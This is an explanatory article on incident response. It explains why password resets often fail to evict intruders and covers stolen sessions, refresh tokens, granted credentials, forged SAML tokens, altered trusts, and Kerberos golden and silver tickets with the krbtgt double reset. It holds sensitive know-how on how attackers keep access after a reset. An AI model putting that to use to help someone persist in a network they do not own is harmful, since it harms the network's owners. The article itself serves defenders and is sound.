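# Why revoking the initial credential rarely evicts an intruder

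## How networks decide whom to admit

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, a key, a certificate, or a short digital statement called a token. Revoking a credential means making systems refuse it before it expires. Revocation is the usual first response to a break-in, but on its own it may not remove the intruder.

In a simple example, an employee types her password into a fake sign-in page. Her IT department notices an odd sign-in, resets the password that afternoon and closes the case, but the next day the intruder is still reading her mail.

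The fake page sat between the employee and the real mail service. When she signed in, it passed her password along and copied the session cookie that the service sent back, a string of characters that her browser sends with every later request so that she need not retype her password. With that copy, the intruder did not have to break in again. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes a phishing kit that worked this way and let its users keep their access after password resets unless someone explicitly revoked the active sessions and tokens. Writing about a similar campaign against energy companies, Microsoft said that "Password resets alone are insufficient." It also warned that an intruder in this position can register their own phone number to receive one-time sign-in codes, and so get back in even after someone has ended the stolen session.

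An intruder is anyone using a network without its owner's permission, however they got in. Persistence is the intruder's continued access after the first way in has closed. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, includes "changed credentials" among the interruptions that intruders try to outlast. Eviction means ending all of an intruder's access, so that they would have to break in again to return. MITRE's *Evict* lists 19 techniques, with separate entries for locking an account, clearing stored tokens and revoking a credential. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also presents eviction as a phase of incident response that needs its own systematic plan.

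Why one credential can stop working while the access it opened carries on is mostly a matter of how modern sign-in works.

### Directories, issuers and verifiers

Many organisations keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's database of a Windows network's users, computers and permissions. A domain controller is a server that holds a copy of that database and checks sign-ins against it. It issues tickets, the form tokens take in Kerberos, the sign-in protocol of Windows networks. Single sign-on lets a user open many applications with one sign-in. Federation extends this to separately run systems, so that one system accepts identities that another has verified.

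In a common form of federation, a company uses Microsoft 365 for mail but has its own servers check its staff. *Abusing AD FS Replication* (Bienstock, 2021) describes the usual set-up. A company server running Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) checks the employee against Active Directory, then issues a signed statement about her in a format called SAML. Microsoft 365 accepts the statement regardless of how the server checked her.

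In all of these products, an issuer, or identity provider, checks who someone is and hands out tokens, and a service called the verifier, or relying party, accepts or refuses those tokens. In the example, AD FS is the issuer and Microsoft 365 is the verifier. Organisations that keep their accounts in the cloud use an issuer such as Microsoft Entra ID. Many keep accounts both on their own servers and in the cloud and synchronise them, so one employee has an account in two directories. Under Microsoft's instructions for cutting off a user in such a mixed environment, the administrator therefore disables both accounts.

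### One sign-in, step by step

Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, break a typical sign-in into six steps. For an employee opening her mail they go roughly as follows:

1. Her browser asks the mail service for her inbox.
2. The mail service redirects the browser to the issuer.
3. The issuer looks up what the policy for that service demands and asks her for it, say a password and a code from her phone.
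4. She supplies both. The issuer writes a token, signs it and gives it to her browser.
5. The browser presents the token to the mail service, which checks it.
6. The mail service opens the inbox.

The password matters only in steps 3 and 4, and the mail service never receives it. From step 5 onwards, access depends entirely on the token.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid require eight items in a token: its issuer, the person it describes, the service it is for, the time it was issued, the period in which it is valid, a unique identifier that guards against reuse, the time of the last real sign-in, and a signature covering the whole token. Three of these matter most at step 5.

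The verifier first checks the token's signature. The issuer signs with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can confirm that it is genuine and that nobody has altered the token since. Some systems use a single shared secret for both signing and verifying. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against this for tokens, though they acknowledge that if each pair of issuer and verifier has its own secret, the theft of one exposes only that pair. The verifier then checks the time and refuses a token outside its period of validity. Finally, it checks the audience, which is the service the issuer made the token for. A token for the payroll system should not open the mail system, and a verifier that skips this check lets a token stolen from one service work on another.

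A single sign-in usually creates more than one token or cookie. An access token gives access to a particular service and, in Entra ID, is valid for one hour by default. The issuer often also provides a longer-lived refresh token, which an application can exchange for a new access token without asking the user to sign in again. Browser-based applications mostly use cookies instead. According to Microsoft, signing in to such an application through Entra ID creates two cookies, one from Entra ID and one from the application, and the application might never send the user back to Entra ID while its own cookie is valid.

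An intruder can still read mail the day after the password is changed by using a refresh token or an application's cookie, neither of which contains the password. An access token that expires after an hour would not last that long.

### Why the verifier does not check back

At step 5 the mail service checks the token without contacting the issuer, because it already has the issuer's public key.

In a stateful system, the issuer keeps a central record of who is signed in, and each application queries that record. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that people typically consider this more secure, because an administrator can revoke a session in one place. They say large systems have moved away from it because central session management has performed poorly at scale, suits automated calls between programs badly, and does not usually work between separate organisations. If every request to every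 application needed a live answer from the issuer, an outage there would also stop every application. Most cloud services therefore use a stateless design, in which the token carries everything the verifier needs, and accept losing some ability to revoke access.

Making tokens very short-lived limits how long they work after access is revoked, but each renewal is another call to the issuer, which brings back the dependence that the stateless design was meant to avoid. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a limit of about an hour. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less pleasant and less reliable without eliminating the risk.

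A verifier that works alone has to treat a valid signature as proof that the issuer made the token, although the signature shows only that somebody used the signing key. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), written after a hacking group had obtained one of the company's signing keys, states that the verifier trusts any request whose signature passes the check against the published key. An intruder with a copy of the signing key can therefore write a token naming any user the key covers, and the verifier cannot tell it from a real one by the signature. A token forged this way skips steps 1 to 4. Nobody typed a password or entered a code from a phone, so resetting a password would make no difference.

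Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe two partial remedies. They advise verifiers to check the context of a request as well as the token's validity, such as whether the request comes from a registered device or an approved network. They also describe a design in which the browser carries only a reference and the verifier collects the token directly from the issuer, which gives the verifier a chance to notice a token that the issuer never made. The second remedy restores a call to the issuer at sign-in, along with that call's drawbacks.

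### Five defensive acts

"Cutting off" an intruder covers at least five actions, which affect different steps of the sequence.

Disabling an account prevents anyone from signing in to it and stops the issuer from renewing its tokens. Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account* recommends this over a password reset during an investigation. Disabling the account doesn't revoke access tokens already issued, which generally work until they expire, or end sessions that applications have opened themselves. It also doesn't affect any other account the intruder controls.

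A password reset is narrower still, since it changes only the right answer to one of the questions in step 3. The account stays open, and sessions that began before the reset can stay open too. NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, therefore tells users to sign out of all sessions as a separate step after changing the password. According to Microsoft's mailbox guide, a reset also does not automatically revoke app passwords, which are extra passwords for programs that cannot handle a second sign-in step. If the account comes from Active Directory, the guide tells administrators to reset the password twice, because an intruder may hold the stored, scrambled form of the old password and be able to use it instead of the password itself.

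Ending a session signs the user out of a service. However, there are several sessions, and they belong to different systems. Entra ID can end its own sessions, but Microsoft says it cannot directly revoke a session cookie issued by an application; the application has to do that. Ending every session still leaves the password valid, so an intruder who has it and can get past any second check can sign in again.

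When a refresh token is revoked, the issuer refuses the next renewal, but the user's password still works. Access tokens are harder to revoke. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025) says that Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked and must expire. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call it "extremely complicated if not technically impossible" to cut off every access token belonging to one user in a stateless system. Microsoft's mailbox guide says that revoking a user's sessions ends active access immediately, but its page on emergency revocation says that the user loses access only when the access token expires. It is safer to assume that access lasts until the token expires.

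Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is an important exception to that delay. It lets the issuer notify certain verifiers, mainly Exchange mail, Teams and SharePoint, when an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's refresh tokens. Those services then refuse the user's existing tokens, even if they have not expired. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate effect but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Where this works, a password reset may well remove the intruder from the mailbox the same afternoon, so the outcome in the opening case is not inevitable.

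The scheme does not, however, cover guest accounts or some combinations of application and service, and people editing a shared document may keep their access until they close it. Microsoft's *Build resilience by using Continuous Access Evaluation* explains that issuers can issue longer-lived tokens and handle fewer requests, because verifiers no longer depend on expiry alone. In these sessions a token can last up to 28 hours. The verifier also checks for a revocation notice against the user's account, but it does not confirm with the issuer that the issuer made this particular token.

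To stop forged tokens, an issuer rotates its signing key. It starts signing with a new key and removes the old public key from its published list. Once verifiers drop the old key, they reject everything signed with it, real or forged. Routine rotation doesn't help in an emergency, because issuers normally let the old and new keys overlap to avoid interrupting service, and a stolen key still works during the overlap. Routine rotation is also infrequent. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend replacing keys at least every 30 days where a cloud provider shares them among customers, every three months where each customer has its own, and every year for a system on an organisation's own premises. On the yearly schedule, a thief who stole a key the day after it came into use could use it for most of a year.

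Even replacing the signing key promptly leaves passwords unchanged and does not end access that no longer depends on the old key. For example, an intruder may have used a forged AD FS statement to sign in to Microsoft 365 and received a refresh token. Microsoft issues that token, so changing the key on the company's own server does not invalidate it. CISA therefore instructs responders always to revoke Microsoft 365 refresh tokens after issuing new AD FS certificates in response to an incident. It lists these two steps as separate countermeasures, along with replacing the secrets that applications use to sign in and removing sign-in devices that an intruder has enrolled.

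## How access outlives the credential it began with

The intruder in the opening example had a session cookie as well as a password. An intruder who has spent days in a company's network may have much more. Five kinds of access can survive a reset of the initial credential: other credentials stolen after entry, sessions and tokens already issued, new credentials granted through ordinary administrative functions, tokens forged with a signing key, and altered trust relationships.

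The kinds of access an intruder can keep differ mainly in where they come from, so a defender has to look in a different place for each. A stolen credential or session belongs to a real user, and the intruder has a copy. A granted credential is one the issuer creates at the intruder's request. The intruder makes a forged token without going through the issuer, and alters a trust so that the system also accepts an issuer the intruder runs.

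### Other credentials stolen along the way

An intruder who controls one machine can often copy credentials that other people have left on it. On a Windows network, the most valuable are those of administrators, which can remain on a machine while the administrator has a session open there. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) examined seven days of sign-in records from one network and found that administrators had left credentials on 362 machines, about 10% of the total.

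The study also mapped which machines gave access to which others. The map had 8,747 links when it included only local administrator accounts, and 547,334 when it also included the credentials left behind. Other networks will have different figures, but these show how far an intruder might get from one ordinary employee's computer.

Resetting the initial password doesn't affect these other credentials, and each needs its own reset. The defender can't reliably list them, because copying a password leaves no record at the issuer. The best substitute is to work out which machines the intruder reached and treat every credential exposed there as stolen.

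### Sessions and tokens already issued

Whether a reset ends an open session depends on the service, and sometimes on who does the resetting. Microsoft's developer documentation page *refresh tokens* lists what various events revoke in Entra ID. When a user changes her password, Entra ID revokes the cookies and refresh tokens that came from signing in with a password. Cookies and tokens from a sign-in without a password, such as with a fingerprint, remain valid. If an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, the non-password tokens also remain valid, but a reset in the Entra admin center revokes them. Entra ID revokes nothing when a password expires. To end every type of cookie and token in the list, someone has to revoke the user's refresh tokens explicitly.

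This list is slightly at odds with Microsoft's account of the Tycoon2FA phishing kit, which let attackers keep their access after password resets. Victims typed their passwords, so according to the list, a password change should have revoked the access Entra ID granted. The difference may come from cookies that applications issue themselves, which the list doesn't cover.

A refresh token that survives lasts 90 days by default for most applications, and each use returns a new one, so regular use can keep the access going indefinitely. Entra ID also leaves the old token valid after an exchange, so the employee's own use of her token does not cancel a thief's copy.

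Consumer websites vary even more. *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (Krause, Suray and colleagues, 2025) tested password changes and resets using accounts created on 111 popular sites. Of the 96 sites that let users change a known password, 8 told the user that all sessions would end. Another 12 said they would end some sessions but keep the user's own, which could remove an intruder just as well. For forgotten-password resets, the figures were 7 and 4 out of 109. These figures count only what sites told users, and some sites may end sessions without mentioning it.

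Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022), in *Pre-hijacked accounts*, tested whether an attacker's session survives when the victim recovers the account. They opened an account under a victim's email address, stayed signed in as the attacker, and then recovered the account as the victim, usually by resetting the password. The attacker's session still worked on 19 of 74 popular services. On 5 of those 19, the attack could also work through a one-time sign-in link without a reset, so they are weaker evidence about resets. The test could also miss services that leave sessions open after a reset, because a service could pass by checking email addresses at sign-up. The tests date from 2021, and at least one service has improved since. LinkedIn's option to end other sessions during a password change was unticked by default, and LinkedIn reversed that default after the researchers reported the problem.

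Kerberos tickets in Windows can also keep working after a password reset. Wolfert, a security blogger, set up a test network in which an intruder held a genuine ticket for a powerful account. By default, such a ticket lasts ten hours, and its holder can renew it for up to seven days. After the password was reset, the ticket still gave the intruder access to the domain controller, and it still worked after a renewal. Disabling the account stopped the intruder, although the ticket had not expired.

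Listing sessions is only partly possible. An issuer can log the tokens it hands out, but the log does not show whether somebody has copied one, and each application tracks its own sessions. Users often have no list. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) found that 33% of sites let users end individual sessions and 27% let them sign out everywhere. In the draft internet standard *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes a single request that a security tool could send to make an issuer revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new sign-in.

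### Credentials granted through ordinary functions

An intruder with enough rights can ask the issuer for a credential of their own. With administrator rights, they can create an account or add a secret to an existing application. Even an ordinary user can usually add a backup email address or phone number.

Resetting the original password leaves all of these in place. Sudhodanan and Paverd tested this too, by attaching the attacker's identity to the account before the victim recovered it. The attacker could still get in afterwards on 12 of 49 services, for example through a linked account at another provider. Instagram, one of the 12, told them that users are responsible for spotting unfamiliar entries in their profiles.

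The issuer has a record of these credentials, so the defender can list and delete them, but it is hard to tell which ones are the intruder's. An intruder's service account (one used by a program instead of a person) may have an ordinary name like "backup2" and a record showing that a real administrator's account created it during office hours, so the record doesn't distinguish it from the company's own service accounts.

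### Tokens forged with a signing key

A password reset does not affect tokens that an intruder forges with a copied signing key. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) describes forged SAML tokens with whatever permissions and lifetime the forger chooses. These tokens stop working only when the signing key is replaced. On AD FS, MITRE advises rotating the key twice in quick succession, because the old key can remain valid alongside the new one after a single rotation. MITRE's *Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets* (2020) recommends a similar double reset for forged Kerberos tickets, known as golden tickets.

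The issuer has no record of a forged token, and the intruder may not create it until the moment of use, so the defender cannot list the forged tokens in advance. Once the intruder uses one, the verifier may record a sign-in that matches no event at the issuer, and MITRE suggests searching for such mismatches. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write in the draft of their guide, since finalised as NIST (2026), that in many real cases of token compromise, only monitoring accounts and logs revealed the compromise.

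Replacing the signing key makes verifiers refuse every forged token, so the defender does not need a list of them. With granted credentials, such as service accounts, a company can see every account but must judge each one separately.

An intruder may also be able to forge signatures without stealing a key if the signature algorithm is weak. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithms or say whether the flaws allow forged signatures. If an algorithm did allow forgery, replacing the key might not help, and the issuer would have to change algorithms.

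### Altered trust relationships

An intruder with enough permissions can change a verifier's settings so that it accepts tokens from an issuer the intruder runs. MITRE groups this with forgery, and the effect is much the same, because the intruder can again sign in as anyone the trust covers. The remedy is different because the intruder signs these tokens with their own key. Replacing the company's key or resetting a password has no effect, so somebody has to remove the verifier's trust in that issuer.

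Anyone who reviews the verifier's configuration can see the setting, but the tokens it lets through do not appear in the records of the company's own issuer.

### Held and makeable credentials

An intruder can use some of these items to obtain others, so counting them is not enough. In Wolfert's test, the ticket gave the intruder access to the domain controller, where they could obtain the account's new password after each reset.

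A simple model captures this. Let H be the set of items that the intruder holds, and let M(H) be everything those items allow the holder to make or obtain, directly or through a chain of steps. If the employee's password is in H, then a new session in her name is in M(H). If an administrator's password is in H, then M(H) includes every account that the administrator could create. **Access ends only when verifiers refuse every item in both sets before the intruder uses one of them to make another.**

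If the defenders revoke a set of items R, the intruder still holds H − R, the items in H that are not in R, and can use them to make M(H − R). If M(H − R) contains replacements for everything in R, the revocation only delays the intruder.

M has to take the whole set into account, because items can work in combination. A password and a phone may together open an account that neither opens alone. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) represents this with diagrams called account access graphs. An "and" in the graph means that a user needs every item below it, so the account is as hard to enter as the hardest item is to get. An "or" means that any one item will do, so the account is only as hard to enter as the easiest item is to get.

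The Take-Grant model, which *Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012) describes, is an older, related model. It represents users and resources as points joined by rights, including a right to take someone else's rights and a right to pass on one's own, and is used to determine whether a given user could eventually reach a given resource. Eviction is also a race, since the intruder can create new items while the defender is revoking old ones.

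### A worked example with six items

In a hypothetical company that runs everything from one directory, anyone acting as administrator can create accounts, set passwords, add trusts and copy the signing key. An intruder who started with one employee's password now holds six items.

| Item | What the intruder can make with it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's password | New sessions in her name | Resetting it |
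| Open session as the employee | Nothing further | Ending the session |
| Administrator's password | Replacements for any item here | Resetting it |
| New service account with administrator's rights | Replacements for any item here | Deleting it |
| Copied signing key | Tokens naming the administrator, and so replacements for any item here | Rotating the key |
| New trust | Sign-ins as the administrator, and so replacements for any item here | Removing the trust |

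If the company resets only the employee's password, five items remain, or four if the service also ends her sessions. The intruder can still do everything they could before, because they can use the administrator's password to change the employee's password again.

The company deals with the six items in the table in order, one a day from Monday to Saturday. By Friday evening, only the trust is left. That night, the intruder uses it to sign in as the administrator and creates a second service account. On Saturday, the company removes the trust and closes the case, but the intruder still has access through the new account.

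Revoking the items in a different order would not have helped. The intruder could have used any one of the last four items in the table to replace the other three, so it would not have mattered which one the company left until the end. The employee's password and session matter less because they lead only to her own account. The company could have left them until after the other four, provided that it revoked the password before ending the session and that the intruder could not use her access to steal another administrator's credentials. The second condition is important because the intruder may have got the administrator's password that way in the first place.

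The slow plan succeeds if the intruder creates no new means of access during the week. An intruder who has lost interest, or who only wanted one mailbox, may well be gone by Saturday, but the company can't know that on Monday.

If verifiers reject all six items at the same moment, H is empty and the intruder has nothing left with which to make more. In practice, the rejections must all take effect before the intruder can act, which is hard to achieve. An access token issued to the administrator's account a minute earlier might work for most of another hour, long enough to create an account. The company needs verifiers that receive revocations immediately, or else it has to look again for new accounts and trusts after the last old token has expired.

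Evicting an intruder also requires a complete list of their means of access, because a single missed item with the same powers would let them back in. Since a defender can't reliably list every stolen password or copied token, it is safer to revoke whole categories than known items. CISA's instructions for revoking Microsoft 365 refresh tokens, for example, cover every user in the organisation.

The example is deliberately harsh because it gives one administrator every power. Many companies divide these powers, for instance by keeping the signing key in hardware that prevents copying, or by having different people administer the cloud and the company's own servers. Each division makes M(H) smaller. With enough divisions, some items can no longer replace others, and the company can safely remove those one after another.

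### Cases that fit awkwardly

Suppose the intruder has registered their own phone as the employee's second factor. The phone is a granted credential because the issuer granted it and has a record of it, so the defender can find and delete it. How dangerous it is depends on the account's recovery settings. If the service always requires both a password and a code, the phone alone gives no access after a password reset. If the service lets anyone with the registered phone choose a new password, the intruder can get back in with the phone alone. The defender can use the classification to work out where to look for the phone, but needs M(H) to determine how much access it gives the intruder.

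A change the intruder has started but not finished is easier to miss. Sudhodanan and Paverd asked services to change an account's email address to the attacker's, then left the confirmation link unopened while the victim reset the password. On 11 of 72 services, the attacker could complete the change afterwards and take the account, though on three of those the victim also had to open the link unwittingly. While the change was pending, a list of the account's current email addresses would not show the attacker's. The link belongs to H and the new address to M(H), so the defender has to both cancel pending requests and delete existing credentials.

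The classification fails outright when an employee resets her password from a machine the intruder controls. The intruder can record the new password as she types it, so the reset achieves nothing. The new password is a stolen credential like any other, but control of the machine fits none of the five kinds, because no system accepts it as proof of identity. Control of the machine still has to count as an item in H, since it gives the intruder every credential typed there. The employee should reset her password from a clean machine, and nobody should sign in on the compromised one until the company has rebuilt it.

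## Golden tickets: forging with a Windows domain's own key

A golden ticket is a Kerberos ticket that an intruder forges with a copy of the key that a Windows network's domain controllers use. The controllers can decrypt the forged ticket just as they decrypt real ones, and it keeps working after the company resets every employee's password.

### The ticket exchange

Suppose an employee wants a file from her company's file server. Duckwall and Delpy (2014), in *Abusing Kerberos*, describe the exchange between her computer, the domain controller and the server, which goes roughly as follows:

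1. She types her password. Her computer turns it into a key and uses that key to encrypt the current time.
2. The domain controller, which stores the same key, decrypts the time. If this works, she must know the password.
3. The controller sends back a ticket-granting ticket containing her name, the groups she belongs to and an expiry time. It encrypts the ticket with a key that her computer does not have.
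4. When she opens the file server, her computer sends the ticket-granting ticket to the controller and asks for a ticket to that server.
5. The controller decrypts the ticket-granting ticket, copies her details into a service ticket and encrypts that with the file server's key.
6. Her computer passes the service ticket to the file server, which decrypts it and lets her in without contacting the controller.

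The groups matter because Windows assigns most permissions through them. A ticket that lists its holder among the domain administrators gives an administrator's powers.

The key in step 3 belongs to an account named krbtgt, short for "Kerberos ticket-granting ticket". Every domain (the accounts and machines that one Active Directory database covers) has one. Windows creates the account with a random password and leaves it disabled, so nobody signs in with it. The controllers derive the key from the account's password, so resetting the password replaces the key. *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises*, by six government cybersecurity agencies, describes krbtgt as the domain's root of trust.

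Her password plays no part after step 2. At step 5 the controller checks only whether the krbtgt key decrypts the ticket and, if it does, accepts what the ticket contains. The controller has no list of issued tickets because Kerberos, as Duckwall and Delpy explain, is another stateless design. Unlike the mail service in the earlier example, which was separate from the issuer, the domain controller both issues and verifies ticket-granting tickets, but it still cannot look up whether it issued a particular one.

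According to Microsoft's *5.1.3 Account Revocation Checking*, standard Kerberos keeps issuing service tickets for as long as the ticket-granting ticket is valid, even if an administrator has since revoked the account. A Windows domain controller checks the account first, but only when the ticket-granting ticket is more than 20 minutes old, which saves some database queries. Microsoft's *3.3.5.7.1 Check Account Policy for Every Session Ticket Request* lists the conditions it checks for: an account that is expired, disabled, locked, or not allowed to sign in at that hour. A changed password isn't among them. That fits the result on Wolfert's test network, where a genuine ticket kept working after a password reset but stopped working once the account was disabled.

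### What a copied key allows

To forge a golden ticket, an intruder must first copy the krbtgt key. That requires administrator control of a domain controller, the right to request copies of its secrets, or a copy of its database, perhaps from a badly protected backup. An intruder with that access already controls the domain. The key lets them keep that control or regain it later.

With the key, the intruder can do step 3 on their own computer, without any connection to the company. They can name any user and any groups, and choose the expiry date. Soria-Machado, Abolins and colleagues at CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, tested this for *Kerberos Golden Ticket Protection* (2014). The forging tool they used made tickets that lasted ten years, while real ones last ten hours by default. The domain's limit on lifetimes made no difference, because the controller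 reads the expiry time from the ticket. In one simulation, the team used a forged ticket six years after creating it.

If the company resets the password of every employee and administrator, the intruder can still present a ticket naming the chief administrator. The controller decrypts it with the krbtgt key, which nobody has changed, and issues a service ticket without needing her password. Disabling her account would be more effective, since the controller would reject the ticket once it was 20 minutes old, but the intruder can forge a new one every few minutes or name somebody else. In 2014, Duckwall and Delpy could even obtain service tickets for users who did not exist, if the forged ticket was new enough to avoid the account check.

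The intruder can also return easily. Soria-Machado and colleagues describe a company that has cleaned up after a first attack without replacing the krbtgt key. The intruder sends the company's staff new phishing emails, and one employee opens one, giving the intruder control of an ordinary workstation without administrator rights even on that machine. The intruder then loads the old forged ticket and regains control of the whole domain.

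Benjamin Delpy had added golden tickets to one of his tools by January 2014, and that August he and Alva Duckwall presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference in a talk titled *Abusing Microsoft Kerberos*. They pointed out that the krbtgt password was the only one in Active Directory that never changed automatically in normal operation. On several live networks they had found krbtgt passwords at least five years old, and their paper shows one last set in April 2005. Their sample was small, but *Active Directory Security Tip #8*, a later guide for administrators, reports that most organisations still have old krbtgt passwords. It adds that if the password has not changed for 15 years, a thief who finds a 15-year-old backup of a domain controller can compromise the domain today.

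It is hard to say how often intruders forge these tickets, because a well-made forgery leaves little evidence. MITRE's catalogue names one hacking group, Ke3chang, that has done so, but it doesn't measure how common the technique is. As with other forged tokens, a mismatch in the logs can reveal the forgery, in this case a service ticket with no logged request for a ticket-granting ticket behind it. An odd lifetime or an outdated form of encryption is another warning sign, although a careful forger will copy the normal values. Because forged tickets can be so hard to detect, the six agencies want organisations to replace the krbtgt key whenever they suspect that an intruder has compromised their domain, whether or not anyone has found a forged ticket.

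### Why one reset is not enough

Domain controllers store the current and previous krbtgt passwords, and a controller that can't decrypt a ticket with the current key tries the previous one. A single password change therefore doesn't immediately invalidate every unexpired ticket in the network. Duckwall and Delpy believed it would, and thought this so disruptive that they advised against trying it until Microsoft published instructions. Microsoft had already been telling administrators to reset the password twice since at least Windows Server 2008, in *Event ID 10*, though only as the remedy for a particular error.

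Two Microsoft engineers, Shaikh and Garg, go through the sequence key by key. Call the stolen key K0, the key from the first reset K1 and the key from the second K2. With default settings and a first reset at eight on a Monday morning, the day goes like this:

| Time | Keys the controllers accept | Real tickets | Tickets forged with K0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 08:00 | K0 and the key before it | Controllers write them with K0 | Work |
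| 08:00, first reset | K1 and K0 | New ones use K1; older ones still work | Work |
| 08:00 to 18:00 | K1 and K0 | The last ones written with K0 expire | Work |
| 18:00 or later, second reset | K2 and K1 | New ones use K2; those written with K1 still work | Fail |

The first krbtgt reset moves the stolen key from "current" to "previous", so the intruder can keep using it until a second reset removes it. If a company resets krbtgt only once a year, a stolen key can work for up to two years, one as the current key and one as the previous key.

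CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) and Microsoft's *Reset the krbtgt password* both give a minimum wait of ten hours, but for different reasons. CISA wants the first new key to reach every domain controller, since a large company may have dozens and a change made on one takes time to copy to the rest. Microsoft bases the figure on the default maximum lifetime of a ticket. After ten hours, every real ticket written with K0 has expired, so pushing K0 out locks out no legitimate users. Both say that a company that has set a longer lifetime should wait longer.

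The two reasons for waiting don't always require the same delay. A controller that receives K1 at noon will have issued tickets with K0 all morning, and the last of those will remain valid until ten in the evening. A controller that has lost contact with the others may still not have K1 after ten hours, or even ten days. Waiting a fixed time is therefore a poor substitute for checking. The script that Microsoft released in 2015 resets the password once and then confirms that every writable controller has the new key.

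Suppose the second reset comes too early, while one branch office's controller still has only K0 and its predecessor. The main office's controllers now accept only K2 and K1, so the two sides have no key in common. Each side rejects the other's tickets, and whether an employee can open a file depends on which controller answers. Controllers also use Kerberos to identify themselves to each other when they copy changes, so the branch controller may be unable to fetch the key it is missing. Shaikh and Garg warn of trust problems for any controller that was not receiving updates during the reset.

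Microsoft chose to keep the previous key, though Kerberos does not require it. Samba, a free alternative to Microsoft's directory software, keeps no previous krbtgt key, so one reset is enough, according to Tranquil IT's guide for Samba administrators, *Resetting the krbtgt account password*. After the reset, however, every computer must get a new ticket-granting ticket the next time it asks for a service. AWS's *Secure your Simple AD directory*, which covers a cloud directory built on Samba, advises scheduling the reset to limit the disruption.

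### The intruder's ten hours

The ten-hour wait protects the company's employees, but it also lets the intruder keep using K0. At noon on Monday, the intruder uses K0 to forge an administrator's ticket, signs in to a domain controller and copies K1. At six the company carries out the second reset on schedule, which removes K0 but keeps K1 as the previous key. The intruder then forges tickets with K1 and can return to copy K2 at any time.

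A third reset would have the same weakness. As long as the intruder can reach a controller, each new key belongs to M(H), the earlier model's set of things they can make or obtain from what they hold. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises*, intruders who want to stay in a domain may copy its database again at regular intervals to pick up changed passwords.

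Advice conflicts on whether to shorten the gap between the two resets. Soria-Machado and colleagues give manual instructions that go straight from the first reset to the second. The *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* from FRSecure, a security consultancy, rejects a rapid double reset under any circumstances, because machines may need restarting before they can sign in again, and restarting them can destroy evidence of what the intruder did. *Active Directory Security Tip #8* recommends waiting at least a week. Tranquil IT warns that too short a gap on a Microsoft domain can break replication between controllers, while too long a gap lets the intruder recover the new key.

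Waiting a week between the two resets is sensible for routine maintenance, when nobody suspects a theft. During an intrusion, it is hard to justify unless the company has first cut the intruder off from every domain controller. Shaikh and Garg say that a gap of ten hours or more reduces disruption but may not improve security. They place the resets after all back doors have been closed, and that order matters at least as much as the length of the gap.

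### What the double reset leaves in place

Even a perfectly timed double reset replaces only one key. The intruder who copied it probably copied the rest of the database too, including the stored form of every user and computer password, which can often be used in place of the password itself. The six agencies therefore call for a coordinated reset of all user and computer passwords along with krbtgt.

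The computers' passwords are easy to overlook, and they allow a smaller forgery called a silver ticket. In step 5 the controller encrypts the service ticket with the file server's key, which comes from the server's own password or from that of the account running the service. An intruder with that password can forge service tickets for that one server and present them directly, without involving a controller. Resetting krbtgt doesn't prevent this, and the company can't count on the password changing by itself. Computers change their passwords every 30 days by default, but each computer starts its own change, and Active Directory still accepts a password that is years overdue. An intruder who controls the server can therefore prevent the change.

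Service tickets that the controller has already issued leave another, temporary gap. If the intruder uses a forged ticket to get a service ticket for the file server one minute before the second reset, the file server can still decrypt it afterward, because it uses its own key and does not consult the controller. Shaikh and Garg list "all AD dependent applications tickets" among those that a reset invalidates, which seems inconsistent with how the exchange works. It is safer to assume that a service ticket lasts until it expires, by default up to ten hours later. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for service ticket* adds that an open connection continues even after the ticket expires, because a server checks the ticket only when the connection begins.

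A company may also have more than one krbtgt key. Each domain has its own, so a company with several domains must reset each one. A read-only domain controller, a restricted kind that companies put in less secure offices, has a separate krbtgt account that the standard procedure does not cover. Companies that let Microsoft's cloud issue Kerberos tickets for their own network have another account, krbtgt_AzureAD, whose key administrators rotate with a different command.

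One of the secrets in the database, the domain's backup key, can't be replaced. Windows encrypts some of each user's data, such as saved passwords, and the backup key can unlock it if the user forgets her password. Although the key is not itself a credential, a thief who has it can keep decrypting any saved passwords and other such data they obtain. Microsoft's only supported remedy is to create a new domain and move every user to it. Partly for such reasons, *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises* warns that full recovery from a golden ticket may mean building a new domain and destroying the old one.

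### Side effects and routine resets

Resetting the krbtgt password is simple, but it can cause problems afterwards. An administrator opens the account and sets a new password, and it doesn't matter what they type, because Windows substitutes a strong random one. Shaikh and Garg have seen domain controllers come under heavy load as every machine requests new tickets at once. Some computers that don't run Windows can't get a new ticket until their old one expires. If someone later restores a domain controller from an old backup, it can no longer copy changes from the others, and the company has to set up a new one instead. Soria-Machado and colleagues add that services that need a password typed at start-up may stop until someone types it. But they point out that a company recovering from the loss of a domain controller has to reset its users' and services' passwords anyway, which causes much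 the same trouble.

The first reset of the krbtgt password becomes riskier the longer a company delays it. CISA warns that if nobody has ever changed the password, the account may depend on outdated encryption, and the reset can then disrupt replication.

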